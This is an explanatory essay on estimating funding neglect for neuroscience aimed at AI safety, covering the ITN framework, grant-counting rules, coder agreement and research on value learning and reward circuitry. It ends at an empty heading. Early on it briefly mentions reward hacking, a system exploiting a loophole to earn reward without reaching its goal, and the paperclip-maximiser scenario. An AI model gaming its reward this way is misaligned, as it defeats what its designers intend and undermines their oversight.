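# Estimating how neglected safety-relevant neuroscience is

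## What a neglectedness estimate measures

Some neuroscientists and AI researchers expect knowledge of the brain to help people build safer AI systems. A few funders already support brain research for that reason, such as the Foresight Institute, a US non-profit that backs work on emerging technologies, through its *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant*. In October 2025, the institute put its total awards at $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year, with typical grants running from $10,000 to over $300,000.

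A funder with a few million dollars needs to know whether safety-relevant neuroscience is short of money. If it is, the funder can pay for good work that nobody else will support; otherwise, the same money would probably do more elsewhere. The usual way to find out is to add up what others already spend. That total depends heavily on which research is counted, because the world spends billions of dollars a year on neuroscience but only a tiny fraction of that on neuroscience meant to make AI safe.

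### Why AI safety funders look at the brain

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its designers or users intend. Designers have to express their wishes in a form that a machine can act on, often a numerical score, and a machine can score well without doing what they wanted. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) notes that this already happens in reward hacking, where a system finds a loophole that earns reward without achieving the goal. It also retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's extreme example of a superintelligent machine whose goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything into paperclips, including people.

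People who estimate neglectedness assume that the problem is worth solving and ask how much effort it already receives. They don't try to settle disputes about the field's premises. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), an analysis of 94 alignment papers, says it is contested whether aligning AI systems with human values can avert catastrophes in which they escape human control. It also finds that researchers have seldom examined what human values are or whose values should count.

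*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) argues that brain research could help make AI safer. Humans are the only known agents with general intelligence, and evolution has shaped their brains in ways that constrain behaviour and let people live in societies. Researchers who understood how the brain implements those constraints might be able to build similar ones into AI systems. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory and a co-author of that paper, suggests in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) that the cooperative instincts of social animals, which humans have harnessed through domestication, could inspire alignment methods.

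An obvious objection is that humans also wage war and favour their own group. Mineault and colleagues reply that researchers should copy selected properties of the brain and leave out the known flaws. They concede that many of the approaches they review remain speculative, and they wrote partly for AI safety funders who were considering neuroscience. Their roadmap is therefore better evidence of which approaches might work than of which are likely to work.

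Much of the research in question falls into four lines:

- Value learning means inferring what people want from their behaviour, judgements or brain activity, and *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes that signals from the brain's valuation regions could reveal far more than the preference ratings developers now use to align models.
- Reward circuitry is the set of brain systems that produce motivation and signal whether events went better or worse than expected, a signal that closely matches one used in machine learning, according to *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025).
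- Whole-brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's activity in enough detail to behave as it does, and its advocates hope that a faithful model of a human brain would have human-like values too.
- Representation comparison measures how similarly brains and AI systems encode the same inputs, which could help developers build models that handle unfamiliar situations more as a person would.

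### The three factors

Neglectedness is one factor in a method for comparing problems that compete for the same money. *ITN framework*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, credits the method to Holden Karnofsky, who devised it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a grant-research project that later became the funder Open Philanthropy. The forum is a discussion site for effective altruists, who try to work out where effort does the most good. The entry credits Owen Cotton-Barratt with a quantitative version in late 2014. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, based its guide *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* on that version. Each factor has a plain-language question and a ratio that defines it exactly.

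| Factor | Question | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Importance, or scale | If people solved the problem, how much better would the world be? | good done ÷ % of the problem solved |
| Solvability, or tractability | If the resources for the problem doubled, what fraction of it would that solve? | % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources |
| Neglectedness | How many people or dollars does the problem already have? | % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar |

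Multiplying the three ratios cancels the percentage solved and the percentage increase in resources. This leaves good done per extra dollar, which is the quantity a funder wants.

Suppose that solving a problem completely would save 100 million years of healthy life, that doubling the resources would solve 1% of it, and that people now spend $10 million a year on it. An extra $100,000 is a 1% increase. At the assumed rate, it would solve 0.01% of the problem and save 10,000 years of healthy life, or 0.1 years per dollar. If current spending were a hundred times larger, at $1 billion a year, and the other two assumptions held, the same $100,000 would be only a 0.01% increase. It would save 100 years, or 0.001 years per dollar, which is a hundredth as much.

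The neglectedness ratio is one divided by current spending. It looks easier to estimate than solvability because it needs only a total, whereas solvability needs a forecast. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* illustrates how widely such forecasts can vary, suggesting that doubling the resources might reduce the damage from an easy problem by 10% to 100% but solve only a further 1% of a slow one.

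Dividing by current spending also assumes that each doubling of resources achieves about as much as the previous one, so each additional dollar achieves less as the total grows. 80,000 Hours considers this the normal pattern, because people take the best opportunities first. For other problems, the EA Forum points to a later framework by Will MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder. It replaces neglectedness with leverage, which measures how existing work affects the cost-effectiveness of additional work, whether returns fall, stay constant or rise.

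80,000 Hours converts annual spending on a problem into a neglectedness score on a logarithmic scale, where a tenfold increase in spending lowers the score by two points. A problem with $10 million a year scores 8, one with $100 million scores 6 and one with $1 billion scores 4. The organisation adds this to the scores for scale and solvability, and is reasonably confident that one problem beats another when their totals differ by four points or more. Two researchers who counted $10 million and $1 billion for the same field would therefore reach totals four points apart, if they gave it the same scores for scale and solvability.

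A neglectedness estimate also depends on how broadly the problem is defined. 80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow problems, such as malaria, tend to look more pressing than broad ones, such as global health, and that a motivated person could exploit this. To guard against it, 80,000 Hours assesses scale and neglectedness for the same problem. A funder who counts only the money for brain research aimed at alignment therefore cannot claim the whole benefit of solving alignment as the scale. The funder can count only the benefit from the part of alignment that brain research could plausibly solve, and nobody knows how large that part is.

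### Three meanings of neglectedness

People use "neglectedness" to mean several things, and a spending total measures only one of them. Caspar Oesterheld's blog post *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* (2017) distinguishes three definitions.

A neglectedness estimate can measure room for promising work, meaning that people could carry out more promising projects if a cause received more resources. This is close to a direct estimate of what extra money would achieve, so its importance is clear, as Oesterheld notes.

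Another is caring about a cause much more than the rest of society does. Paul Christiano argues in 80,000 Hours' *Neglectedness and impact* (2014) that someone who cares about an output K times more than society at large should, all else equal, expect spending on that output to be K times as effective as other spending. A person who gives future generations ten times the usual weight would expect work that benefits those generations to have about ten times the impact, judged by that person's own values.

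The remaining definition is the resources now committed to a problem, in people or dollars. Someone who adds up grants is measuring this.

Oesterheld argues that the resources committed to a problem and the gap between one's own concern and society's matter only as proxies for how much room there is for promising work. He expects most people to use these proxies anyway because they are easier to measure. He thinks it is hard to estimate how much work remains from the total resources committed, because diminishing returns can set in at different scales and follow differently shaped curves. For example, ten million dollars might fund all the good ideas in a small theoretical field but barely equip a few laboratories in an experimental one.

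A total can also be low for good reasons. 80,000 Hours treats neglectedness as a useful sign only where others neglect an area for bad reasons, such as when society undervalues the people who would benefit or the subject falls between two academic disciplines. Brain research for AI safety does fall between two disciplines, but informed funders may also have looked at it and judged the work too speculative, and spending would be low in either case. Saulius Šimčikas also notes, in an essay listed in EA Forum's *Neglectedness*, that in very new areas the cost of setting up can cancel the advantage of being early.

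### Direct and indirect effort

Even the amount of money spent on a problem is ambiguous, because people often make progress on a problem while trying to do something else. 80,000 Hours uses "direct effort" for the work of groups consciously focused on a problem. Indirect effort comes from groups that happen to help while pursuing their own interests or working on an adjacent problem.

80,000 Hours uses research on ageing as an example. Almost two thirds of global ill health results from ageing in some way, yet only a tiny number of institutes try to prevent its physical causes rather than treat consequences such as cancer, stroke and Alzheimer's disease. Measured by direct effort, ageing is highly neglected. But biomedical research in general receives far more money, and many parts of it answer related questions or develop methods that ageing researchers can use. This work is poorly targeted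 on ageing, but there is so much of it that 80,000 Hours thinks it probably accounts for most of the progress on preventing ageing. The organisation gives no figures to support this judgement, but it is plausible, because even a small useful part of a large budget can exceed the whole of a small one.

Cancer and diabetes laboratories may already have run some of the most promising experiments relevant to ageing. A donor who looks only at ageing institutes could mistake ageing for an almost untouched field, when they would be funding what the other laboratories left undone. 80,000 Hours nevertheless usually scores only direct effort, because indirect effort is hard to measure and even harder to adjust for its usefulness. It accounts for indirect effort under solvability instead, reasoning that extra direct work will solve a problem more slowly if other groups have already tried many of the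 promising approaches.

Indirect effort also weakens the argument that work is neglected because society cares less about it than the funder does. That argument holds when society funds little of the work because it places little value on it. But a health agency with no interest in AI may fund large studies of motivation to treat addiction or depression. An AI safety funder may care about the risks of AI a hundred times more than the agency does and still find that the agency has paid for many of the results the funder wants.

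Mineault and colleagues report that researchers understand the reward pathways for food, a prime target for obesity treatments, relatively well. Researchers understand the drives behind social instincts, affection and parental care much less well, but these may be more valuable to study for alignment. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose proposal Mineault and colleagues summarise, wants to reverse-engineer the innate drives beneath human social and moral intuitions and build edited versions of them into AI systems. A large total for research on reward could therefore include a lot of work on appetite and very little on the social drives that interest Byrnes.

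It is hard to measure how neglected safety-relevant neuroscience is. If much of neuroscience bears on alignment, then people who want to treat disease or understand perception pay for most of the relevant work, and they have no reason to label their grants as alignment research. Counting only the labelled grants would therefore miss most of the relevant funding, but counting all of neuroscience would include a vast amount of work with no bearing on AI. Any total in between depends on a judgement about which grants help with alignment, and by how much.

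## Choosing a rule for what counts as relevant

Adding up grants requires a counting rule to determine whether each grant counts toward the total and at what weight. Four rules are plausible for safety-relevant neuroscience, and the same grant can count very differently depending on the rule.

Suppose a health agency pays a university laboratory $400,000 a year for five years to study dopamine in addiction. Dopamine is a chemical messenger, and many of the neurons that release it fire more when a reward is better than expected. The researchers record dopamine release in rats that press a lever for cocaine, to find out whether the signal fades as the rats learn to expect the drug. Their grant application discusses treatments for addiction and never mentions AI. Three years later, two alignment researchers use the published recordings to test a model of how a learning system could come to pursue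 its reward signal at the expense of everything else.

The table shows what a coder, the person who sorts the grants, would do with this one.

| Rule | Question the coder asks | Evidence in the record | Amount counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Do the funder or researchers say that the grant should help AI safety? | Call for proposals, application, award notice | $0 |
| Subject | Does the grant study a topic on the list? | Title, abstract, keywords | $400,000 a year |
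| Use | Have alignment researchers used its results? | Citations, data and code in alignment papers | $0 at first, then $400,000 a year |
| Weighted | How much is a dollar of this grant worth to alignment, compared with a dollar of direct effort? | Research plan, read by someone who knows both fields | $8,000 a year at a weight of 2% |

### What each rule gets wrong

The purpose rule has long been used in foreign aid. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, asks donor governments to tag aid projects with "Rio markers", which show whether a project pursues the aims of the environmental conventions linked to the 1992 Rio summit. Under the OECD's *Reporting Rio markers and Environmental-related development finance* (2026), officials judge a project by the objective stated in the documents that justify its funding, and ignore side effects. A project that prepares a health system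 for an increase in insect-borne disease caused by climate change qualifies for the climate adaptation marker. A project to treat the same diseases does not qualify if its documents don't mention climate change, even if it would help just as much.

Donors also grade aid projects by purpose. *Assessing the credibility of how climate adaptation aid projects are categorised* (Weikmans, Roberts and colleagues, 2017) explains that a project scores 2 if, in theory, the donor would not have funded it without the climate objective, 1 if the donor had other main aims but adjusted the project to serve the climate as well, and 0 otherwise. A coder of neuroscience grants can apply the test for a score of 2 by asking whether the funder would have paid for the work without the safety aim.

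The purpose rule includes grants whose applicants wrote a paragraph on AI safety and then planned something unrelated. It can also count too much of a genuine grant, just as a Rio marker covers a whole activity, including parts that the OECD notes have little to do with the climate. Most importantly, the purpose rule misses work like the dopamine study. It suits a funder who wants to know who else would fund this research for the sake of safety, because a new grant might duplicate or displace those funders' money.

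A project's purpose can differ from its subject even when the records are perfect. The OECD's *Government budget allocations for R&D* (2015) gives the example of a defence ministry that pays for research on fuel cells to power remote military posts. The research is about energy, but its primary objective is defence. The OECD recommends classifying it under defence because these statistics are meant to document government policy. The International Energy Agency keeps a separate, broader series organised by energy topic, with a branch for hydrogen and fuel cells, and the OECD warns readers not to confuse the two.

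A coder who applies the subject rule first needs a list of topics, and the total depends on how broad those topics are. "Reward circuitry" includes the dopamine study and a great deal of work on appetite, most of which "social reward" would exclude. Keyword searches make the total even less reliable if nobody reads the results. Michaelowa and Michaelowa (2010), in *Coding Error or Statistical Embellishment?*, searched the descriptions of 636,962 aid projects for terms related to cutting greenhouse gas emissions. They found more than 30,000 candidates but, after reading them, accepted only about 6,000 as relevant. In neuroscience, a search for "alignment" would return many papers about lining up brain scans.

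The subject rule also misses useful research on topics nobody thought to list. But it suits a donor who wants to find out what scientists already know and which people have the skills to learn more.

The use rule judges relevance by whether alignment researchers have used the work, rather than by the funder's intentions or the coder's list. A citation alone doesn't show use. Alignment researchers may cite a dopamine paper in an opening sentence and never draw on its data, so a coder should count a paper only if they used its method, dataset or findings in their argument. The rule also misses recent grants that have not yet produced papers, and older discoveries that people now learn from textbooks. In a field with few alignment researchers, good work can go uncounted for years because so few people are there to use it. The use rule therefore suits a review of which kinds of past research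 proved useful, but it is a poor guide to how much relevant work is now under way.

Under the weighted rule, the coder multiplies each grant by a relevance weight, which is how much a dollar of indirect effort is worth to alignment as a fraction of a dollar of direct effort. This rule comes closest to what a funder needs when comparing brain research with other causes, because it counts part of the dopamine study's funding as safety research, rather than all or none of it. But grant records don't include the weight, so someone has to judge it, and a small error in the weight of a large budget causes a large error in the total.

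The European Commission ran into this problem when it counted the European Union's climate spending for 2014–2020. It applied coefficients such as 100% for a significant expected contribution to climate action and 40% for a moderate one, and reported €216 billion. The European Court of Auditors reassessed the coefficients in *Climate spending in the 2014-2020 EU budget* (2022) and concluded that the Commission had overstated the total by at least €72 billion. An effective weight of only 8% on one large block of payments to farmers had contributed €17.5 billion to the reported total, and the auditors thought the right weight was close to zero. They described their own figures as indicative because they also relied on judgement and limited data.

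The differences grow when a coder applies the rules to a whole field. Suppose funders spend $5 million a year on brain research labelled as AI safety and $200 million on 500 grants like the dopamine study. Suppose also that alignment researchers have used the results of ten of those grants and of half the labelled work, measured by funding.

- The purpose rule gives $5 million.
- The subject rule gives $205 million, if the labelled work is also on the list.
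- The use rule gives $6.5 million.
- The weighted rule gives $9 million at a weight of 2%, or $45 million at 20%.

On 80,000 Hours' neglectedness scale, moving from the purpose rule to the subject rule lowers this invented field's score by 3.2 points. Moving from the purpose rule to the weighted rule lowers it by half a point at a weight of 2% and by 1.9 points at 20%. A funder who would make the same decision whether the field's funding was counted as $5 million or $205 million doesn't need to choose between the rules.

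### Dollars, people or papers

Research statisticians record both staff and funding, and the two can rank fields in opposite orders. Suppose a theoretical field employs 40 full-time researchers on $6 million a year and publishes 60 papers. An experimental field employs 20 researchers on $10 million, because animals and microscopes are expensive, and publishes 20 papers. The theoretical field is more neglected when measured in dollars, but the experimental field is more neglected when measured in people or papers.

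Dollars are the natural unit for a funder deciding where to spend its next dollar. Full-time researchers are a better unit when the field is short of trained people and money cannot quickly produce more. A professor who spends one day a week on the topic should then count as a fifth of a researcher. Papers are easy to find and include work by companies that publish no grant records. But they appear years after the spending, and a short commentary counts as much as a paper presenting a dataset that took a decade to collect.

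Counting grants is a poor substitute for adding up their value. When Weikmans and colleagues checked the aid that donors had marked as mainly intended for climate adaptation, the number of projects fell 37%, from 1,393 to 874, but the money fell by more than half, from almost $2.7 billion to $1.2 billion. An earlier audit by Junghans and Harmeling, which they review, found that a sixth of the projects marked for 2010 had a budget of zero, while the ten most expensive accounted for a third of the money.

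The estimate for a given year also depends on how the coder dates the funding. The dopamine grant counts as $400,000 a year if the coder spreads it over its five years, but as $2 million in the first year if the coder enters the whole award then. Either choice is defensible as long as the coder treats every grant the same way.

### Labels follow the money

A laboratory that applies to a programme like the Foresight Institute's has a strong incentive to stress AI safety. If it proposes the same experiment to a health agency, it will probably write about patients and leave AI out. Under the purpose rule, only the first grant counts, even though both would fund the same work.

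The best evidence that incentives affect how projects are labeled comes from climate aid, so applying it to AI safety is an inference. Michaelowa and Michaelowa studied 21 donor governments and reasoned that a government can win credit with voters by marking ordinary aid as climate aid, without cutting anything else. Donors had marked 10,414 projects as relevant to the climate. The researchers judged 4,321 of them clearly relevant and 3,226 clearly irrelevant, and could not classify the other 2,867 because the descriptions had too little detail. The marked projects included a Belgian film festival and an American study of elephant calls. Their statistical analysis found that political factors systematically influenced the marking, but the researchers also blamed carelessness and confusion about what the marker meant.

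Donors also left many relevant projects unmarked. Michaelowa and Michaelowa found 12,238 of these, though most concerned adaptation to climate change, which the marker did not officially cover at the time. For cutting emissions, which it did cover, donors marked 2,798 relevant projects and missed 3,254, more than half of the total. Donors had also wrongly marked thousands of projects. A purpose count of neuroscience could easily contain both kinds of error.

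Incentives to relabel existing work can also create a false trend. Development Initiatives' *Climate finance* reports that the share of bilateral aid with a climate marker has risen from 7% to 27% since 2009, and cites a study that found projects relabelled as climate finance halfway through. The Center for Global Development (2020) argues that much of the recent growth in aid marked as cutting emissions came from relabelling existing kinds of work. If a large AI safety funder began to support neuroscience, labelled spending would rise partly because laboratories relabelled their existing research. A coder can check for this by comparing the methods and hypotheses in a laboratory's successive applications. If they are unchanged, the new label does not reflect a new line of research.

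The people doing the counting also have incentives. An advocate who wants brain research to look neglected will prefer the purpose rule, while a sceptic can make the field look crowded by counting a broad list of subjects as relevant. Development Initiatives points out that the statisticians who review donors' climate markers aren't responsible for meeting spending targets. People who estimate neglectedness should be similarly independent of the result. At a minimum, they should choose the rule and write it down before seeing any totals.

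### Testing a rule with two coders

A rule is useful only if different people can apply it to the same grants and get similar answers. To test this, the estimator first writes a codebook, which is a set of instructions detailed enough for a stranger to follow. For the subject rule, it would list the topics, with examples on either side of each boundary. It would also cover which documents to read and what to do when a grant covers several topics or the abstract is too short to judge. Two people then code the same grants without seeing each other's answers or knowing which total anyone hopes for.

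Suppose that they code 100 grants and get these results:

| | Second coder: relevant | Second coder: not relevant |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: relevant | 12 | 7 |
| First coder: not relevant | 7 | 74 |

They agree on 86 grants out of 100, which sounds good. But most of the grants are irrelevant, so two people who mostly answered "no" would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

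kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Each coder said "relevant" for 19% of the grants and "not relevant" for 81%. If they had answered at random at those rates, both would have said "relevant" for 0.19 × 0.19, or 3.6% of the grants, and "not relevant" for 0.81 × 0.81, or 65.6%. They would therefore have agreed on about 69% of the grants by chance. Kappa is (0.86 − 0.69) ÷ (1 − 0.69), or about 0.55, so the coders achieved a little over half of the agreement that was possible beyond chance.

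The coders could also reach 86% agreement with a much worse codebook. If they had agreed that one of the 100 grants was relevant and 85 were not, and each had again picked seven that the other rejected, kappa would be about 0.05. The codebook would then be nearly useless for finding relevant grants.

In the original example, each coder counts 19 grants, but they agree on only 12 of the 26 that at least one of them accepted. If every grant is worth $400,000 a year, the total is $4.8 million for the grants that both accepted and $10.4 million for those that either accepted. That difference changes the score on 80,000 Hours' scale by about 0.7 points, much less than the 3.2 points between the purpose and subject rules in the invented field. An estimator with limited time should therefore settle the rule before refining the coding.

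The 14 disputed grants show where the codebook needs work. For example, most of them may be studies of appetite, and the codebook may not make clear whether appetite counts as reward. After fixing the instructions, the coders should test them on new grants, since they have already discussed the old ones. With a sample of only 100, a rough 95% interval around this kappa runs from 0.32 to 0.77, so a modest improvement in the next round could be luck. Under the weighted rule, coders give numbers instead of a yes or no, so they should compare their weights directly and report how far the totals differ.

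A high kappa shows that people can apply a rule consistently, but not that the rule picks out research that helps with alignment, since two coders with the same bad instructions can agree perfectly.

### How recoding changed the climate-aid total

Weikmans and colleagues carried out one of the most thorough audits of this kind. They read the title and description of all 5,200 projects that OECD donors had marked as related to climate adaptation in 2012. The United States was missing because it had marked no projects that year. They used the OECD's own definitions and scores, and added a code for projects whose descriptions gave too little detail to judge.

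They confirmed 1,317 projects, about a quarter of the total. Another 3,444 had no explicit adaptation objective, and they could not classify the remaining 439. They confirmed only $2.35 billion of the $10.1 billion that donors had claimed as adaptation aid. Eight of the ten largest projects had scores that were too high. Many of the rejected projects were other kinds of environmental work, which suggests that officials had confused adaptation with environmental protection.

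The audit has weaknesses that anyone estimating neuroscience spending should try to avoid. The researchers lacked the resources to code the projects more than once, so they could not report a kappa for the full set. They also relied on short public descriptions, while some of the donors' officials may have read the full project files. Finally, they examined only projects that donors had already marked, so they could lower the total but not raise it. An audit of grants labelled "AI safety" would have the same limitation, because it would miss every dopamine study without that label.

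Later work shows how much the short descriptions mattered. In *Using Text Classification with a Bayesian Correction for Estimating Overreporting*, Borst, Wencker and Niekler (2022) trained a language model on 4,757 of the hand-coded projects to imitate the audit's decisions. They then tested it on 117 other projects that experts had assessed for the charity CARE using detailed project information. The experts thought that donors had overstated the climate relevance of 22% of these projects. The model's estimate, based only on the short descriptions, was 54%.

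Borst and colleagues used this gap to correct a much larger count. Across 46,280 marked projects from five large donors between 2010 and 2019, the model's estimate of overstatement was 75%. After adjusting for how often the model and the experts agreed, they estimated 32%, with a 95% credible interval from 20% to 48%. The interval is wide because the correction rests on only 117 projects. Either figure would mean that donors overstated a good deal, but the stricter reading of the same aid data gives an estimate more than twice as high.

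In *Consistent and Replicable Estimation of Bilateral Climate Finance*, Toetzke, Stünzi and Egli (2022) ran a different classifier on 2.7 million aid projects and also concluded that estimates from the markers may be much too high.

Neuroscience coders will face the same choice between reading short abstracts for thousands of grants and full research plans for a few. They can do both by coding every abstract, then asking experts to read the full plans for a random sample that includes grants the first coders rejected. If coders find 10 relevant grants in the sample from the abstracts and experts find 15 from the full plans, the estimator can multiply the total found from all abstracts by 1.5. With so few relevant grants in the sample, that multiplier would be very uncertain, so the estimator should report a range around the corrected total.

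## Sorting four lines of brain research

Mineault and colleagues provide the fullest list of topics for a subject-rule codebook, describing eight ways neuroscience might make AI safer. Their abstract groups the proposals under five headings, so the count can differ between summaries of the paper.

| Route | What it might contribute | Closest of the four lines |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineer sensory systems | Perception that copes with unfamiliar or misleading inputs | Representation comparison |
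| Simulate brains together with bodies | A simulated mind that behaves safely for the reasons people do | Whole-brain emulation |
| Build detailed biophysical brain models | The same, built up from wiring and cell properties | Whole-brain emulation |
| Develop better cognitive architectures | Systems with separate parts that engineers can inspect | None |
| Fine-tune AI on brain data | Concepts and judgements closer to human ones | Value learning, representation comparison |
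| Train AI through an evolutionary curriculum | Social behaviour that develops in stages | None |
| Infer the brain's loss functions | Goals and motives modelled on the brain's own | Value learning, reward circuitry |
| Use neuroscience methods for interpretability | Ways to check what an AI system is doing internally | None |

Three of the eight routes fall outside the four lines, and leaving them out could distort an estimate. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained AI system, probably has the best record of all eight. Researchers who studied an image-recognition network measured how strongly its artificial neurons responded to curves at different angles, much as neuroscientists have long done with cells in the visual cortex. They then built a circuit by hand that reproduced the main findings. Mineault and colleagues count neuroscience-inspired interpretability among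 the few ways brain research has already helped AI safety. They also suspect that AI researchers may have absorbed many of the useful ideas, in which case new grants might achieve less than the old ones did.

A coder can sort studies within the four lines by writing out the steps from each study's finding to a change in an AI system. A study clearly counts if it would supply one of those steps. It is borderline if it would help only when combined with a further, uncertain result. It shares only vocabulary with alignment if the steps would be the same without it.

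### Value learning

Researchers who want an AI system to learn a person's values can record the person's choices and infer which values explain them. They can then train the system to bring about outcomes that score well on those values. AI researchers call inferring goals from behaviour inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning goes from a known reward to behaviour.

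The inference needs a model of how values produce choices. A common one assumes that people usually, but not always, pick the option they value more:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−b × (value of A − value of B)))

The number b measures how consistently the person follows their values. Suppose someone picks salad over cake on 73% of days. The formula fits equally well if salad is worth one unit more to them than cake and b is 1, or if it is worth half a unit more and b is 2. So we can't tell from the choices alone whether the person has a strong preference and erratic habits or a mild preference and steady habits. We also can't tell whether they want the salad or feel obliged to eat it.

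Brain data might help here. Researchers in neuroeconomics, the study of how brains make decisions, scan people while they choose and look for activity that rises with the value of an option. A reliable signal of this kind could show how much the person cares about the difference between salad and cake. Mineault and colleagues think that adding brain data to inverse reinforcement learning could make its answers less ambiguous, but they say few researchers have explored the combination. But researchers generally have to calibrate a brain signal against choices or ratings before they can read it as value. If they calibrate it with the same model of choice, they bring back the assumption they hoped to replace.

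One study clearly counts as safety-relevant because it put data on human moral judgement directly into an AI system. It fine-tuned (further trained) existing large language models on brain scans of people making moral decisions. The scans came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity. The researchers found no benefit, but Mineault and colleagues think this may simply be because the study had so little data. The work still belongs in the total because a neglectedness estimate measures effort rather than success.

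Research with the Iowa gambling task is a borderline case. Players draw cards from several decks and gradually learn which ones pay best. The task could help researchers model how people make mistakes, which would help them infer people's values from their choices. But the experimenter has already told the players what to pursue, so their choices reveal little about what else they care about. Mineault and colleagues similarly criticize much of the non-invasive research on human reward because each task isolates one mechanism, which makes it ill-suited to recovering people's underlying motives.

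Some vision research shares only vocabulary with value learning. Neuroscientists have used inception loops to find the "preferred stimulus" of a neuron in the visual cortex. They train a network to predict the neuron's responses, use it to generate an image that should excite the neuron strongly, and show that image to the animal. The neuron's "preference" is its strongest response, which is not evidence of what the animal wants. The same experiment could reasonably count under representation comparison, so the codebook should specify which line takes precedence so that coders don't count the funding twice.

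Value learning without brain data has already changed how developers build AI. They routinely train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The open question for this estimate is what neuroscience would add. Mineault and colleagues suggest that brain data is worth collecting when it reveals something behaviour does not, or when it supplies more information per dollar. They see the most promise in moral judgement, social intuition and cases where people's intentions differ from their actions.

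The information-per-dollar test is hard to pass. Mineault and colleagues cite an estimate that many kinds of human behaviour convey at most about 10 bits per second, where one bit answers a yes-or-no question. In their survey, the fastest speech decoder with implanted electrodes reached about 13 bits per second, and an fMRI text decoder reached about 7. But these are speeds for recovering words. Nobody has measured how quickly a scanner can recover a person's values, and asking people for ratings is much cheaper than scanning them or operating on them.

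Mineault and colleagues had not seen a clear demonstration that fine-tuning on brain data helps with a problem directly relevant to AI safety. The success of value learning has so far come from behavioural data.

### Reward circuitry

Many of the brain's dopamine neurons signal a reward prediction error, which is the gap between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. Machine learning researchers write this error, δ, as:

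δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received. V(now) is the future reward the learner expected from its previous situation, and V(next) is what it expects from its new one. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learner then adjusts V(now) by a fraction of the error.

Suppose a monkey expects nothing and gets one unit of juice, with no more to follow. V(now) and V(next) are both zero, so the error is 1. If the monkey corrects half of each error, it expects 0.5 units the next time, and the error falls to 0.5, then to 0.25. Once the monkey fully expects the juice, getting it produces no error, while missing it produces an error of −1. Dopamine neurons follow much the same pattern, including a dip in firing when an expected reward doesn't arrive.

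The formula describes how an animal learns from rewards, but it takes r as given. The rule that sets r, called the reward function, matters more for alignment, because a system that learns quickly from a badly chosen reward becomes better at doing the wrong thing. Mineault and colleagues describe a rich literature on reinforcement learning in the brain but surprisingly little work on how the brain encodes intrinsic rewards, which come from an animal's own drives. Experimenters can study learning without solving that problem by using juice as the reward.

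Byrnes's agenda focuses on the reward function. As Mineault and colleagues describe it, he divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the neocortex, learns from scratch during an animal's life, and Byrnes estimates that it makes up about 96% of the brain. The steering subsystem lies largely in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and the genome fixes most of its wiring. It sends rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem. Byrnes claims that all human goals, including those behind altruism and cooperation, ultimately come from relatively simple circuits in the steering subsystem.

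If he is right, neuroscientists could find out which events trigger a social drive and how strongly, and write the result as part of a reward function. Engineers could leave out drives such as aggression, train an AI system on the rest and test whether it came to care about people. These steps lead all the way from brain research to an AI system, but nobody understands human social drives well enough to take the first one.

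The agenda depends on assumptions that neuroscience alone cannot settle. One is that developers will build advanced AI that learns from a reward function roughly as animals do. A developer who trains a model mainly on text and human ratings has no obvious place to add a drive copied from the hypothalamus. Another is that social drives would produce decent behaviour in a system that never had a body, a childhood or a family. Mineault and colleagues note that the environment strongly shapes which rewards people learn to seek, such as money and cultural approval, within limits set by innate rewards. Engineers would gain less from copying innate drives if human decency depends heavily on upbringing.

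Some features of biological reward look useful for safety. An animal's drives compete, and many of them fade as the animal satisfies them. Water, for example, stops being rewarding once the animal has drunk enough. Mineault and colleagues argue that an AI system with drives like these would get less and less reward from making paperclips and would probably stop before causing a catastrophe. That is plausible, but a system designed to obtain a fixed amount of something could still do a lot of harm to secure its supply.

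Researchers might also work out rewards from dopamine recordings by rearranging the formula:

r = δ + V(now) − γV(next)

Suppose recordings show an error of 0.2 and the animal expects nothing further. If it had expected 0.7 units of reward, it must have received 0.9, but if it had expected 0.3, it received 0.5. Researchers have to infer the animal's expectation, and any mistake in it shifts the estimated reward by the same amount. Mineault and colleagues add that dopamine neurons carry varied signals, which also depend on internal states such as thirst.

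Studies that trace the circuits behind social needs in mice clearly count as safety-relevant, whatever their funders intended, because they examine a drive for company at the level where Byrnes expects to find the reward function.

Research on songbirds is a borderline case. A young bird memorises an adult tutor's song and practises until its own song matches. Its dopamine neurons fire more when its singing sounds better than expected and less when it sounds worse. The bird's brain therefore rewards it for meeting a standard it learned from another bird, and people might adopt moral standards from their parents and teachers in a similar way. But this circuit evaluates the sound of a song, and nobody knows whether human moral learning works like this.

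Research on deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease shares only vocabulary with safety-relevant neuroscience. The disease kills dopamine neurons and makes movement difficult, and surgeons implant electrodes to relieve the symptoms. An abstract may mention dopamine, the basal ganglia and reward, but an AI developer would learn nothing about which rewards to use from a trial that compares electrode settings.

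Addiction research is harder to sort in bulk. Recordings like those in the earlier cocaine example could help alignment researchers, but a trial of a drug to reduce cravings probably would not. A coder therefore cannot classify every grant labelled "dopamine" the same way. The size of that literature reflects funders' concern with disease more than interest in social drives.

The history of the prediction error gives limited support to the idea that reward research helps AI. *NeuroAI and Beyond* lists it among the neuroscience discoveries behind major advances in AI, but states that the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto formalised the same signal independently of Wolfram Schultz's recordings from dopamine neurons. The match suggests that brains and machines can solve a learning problem in the same way, but it does not show that reward research has made any AI system safer.

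### Whole-brain emulation

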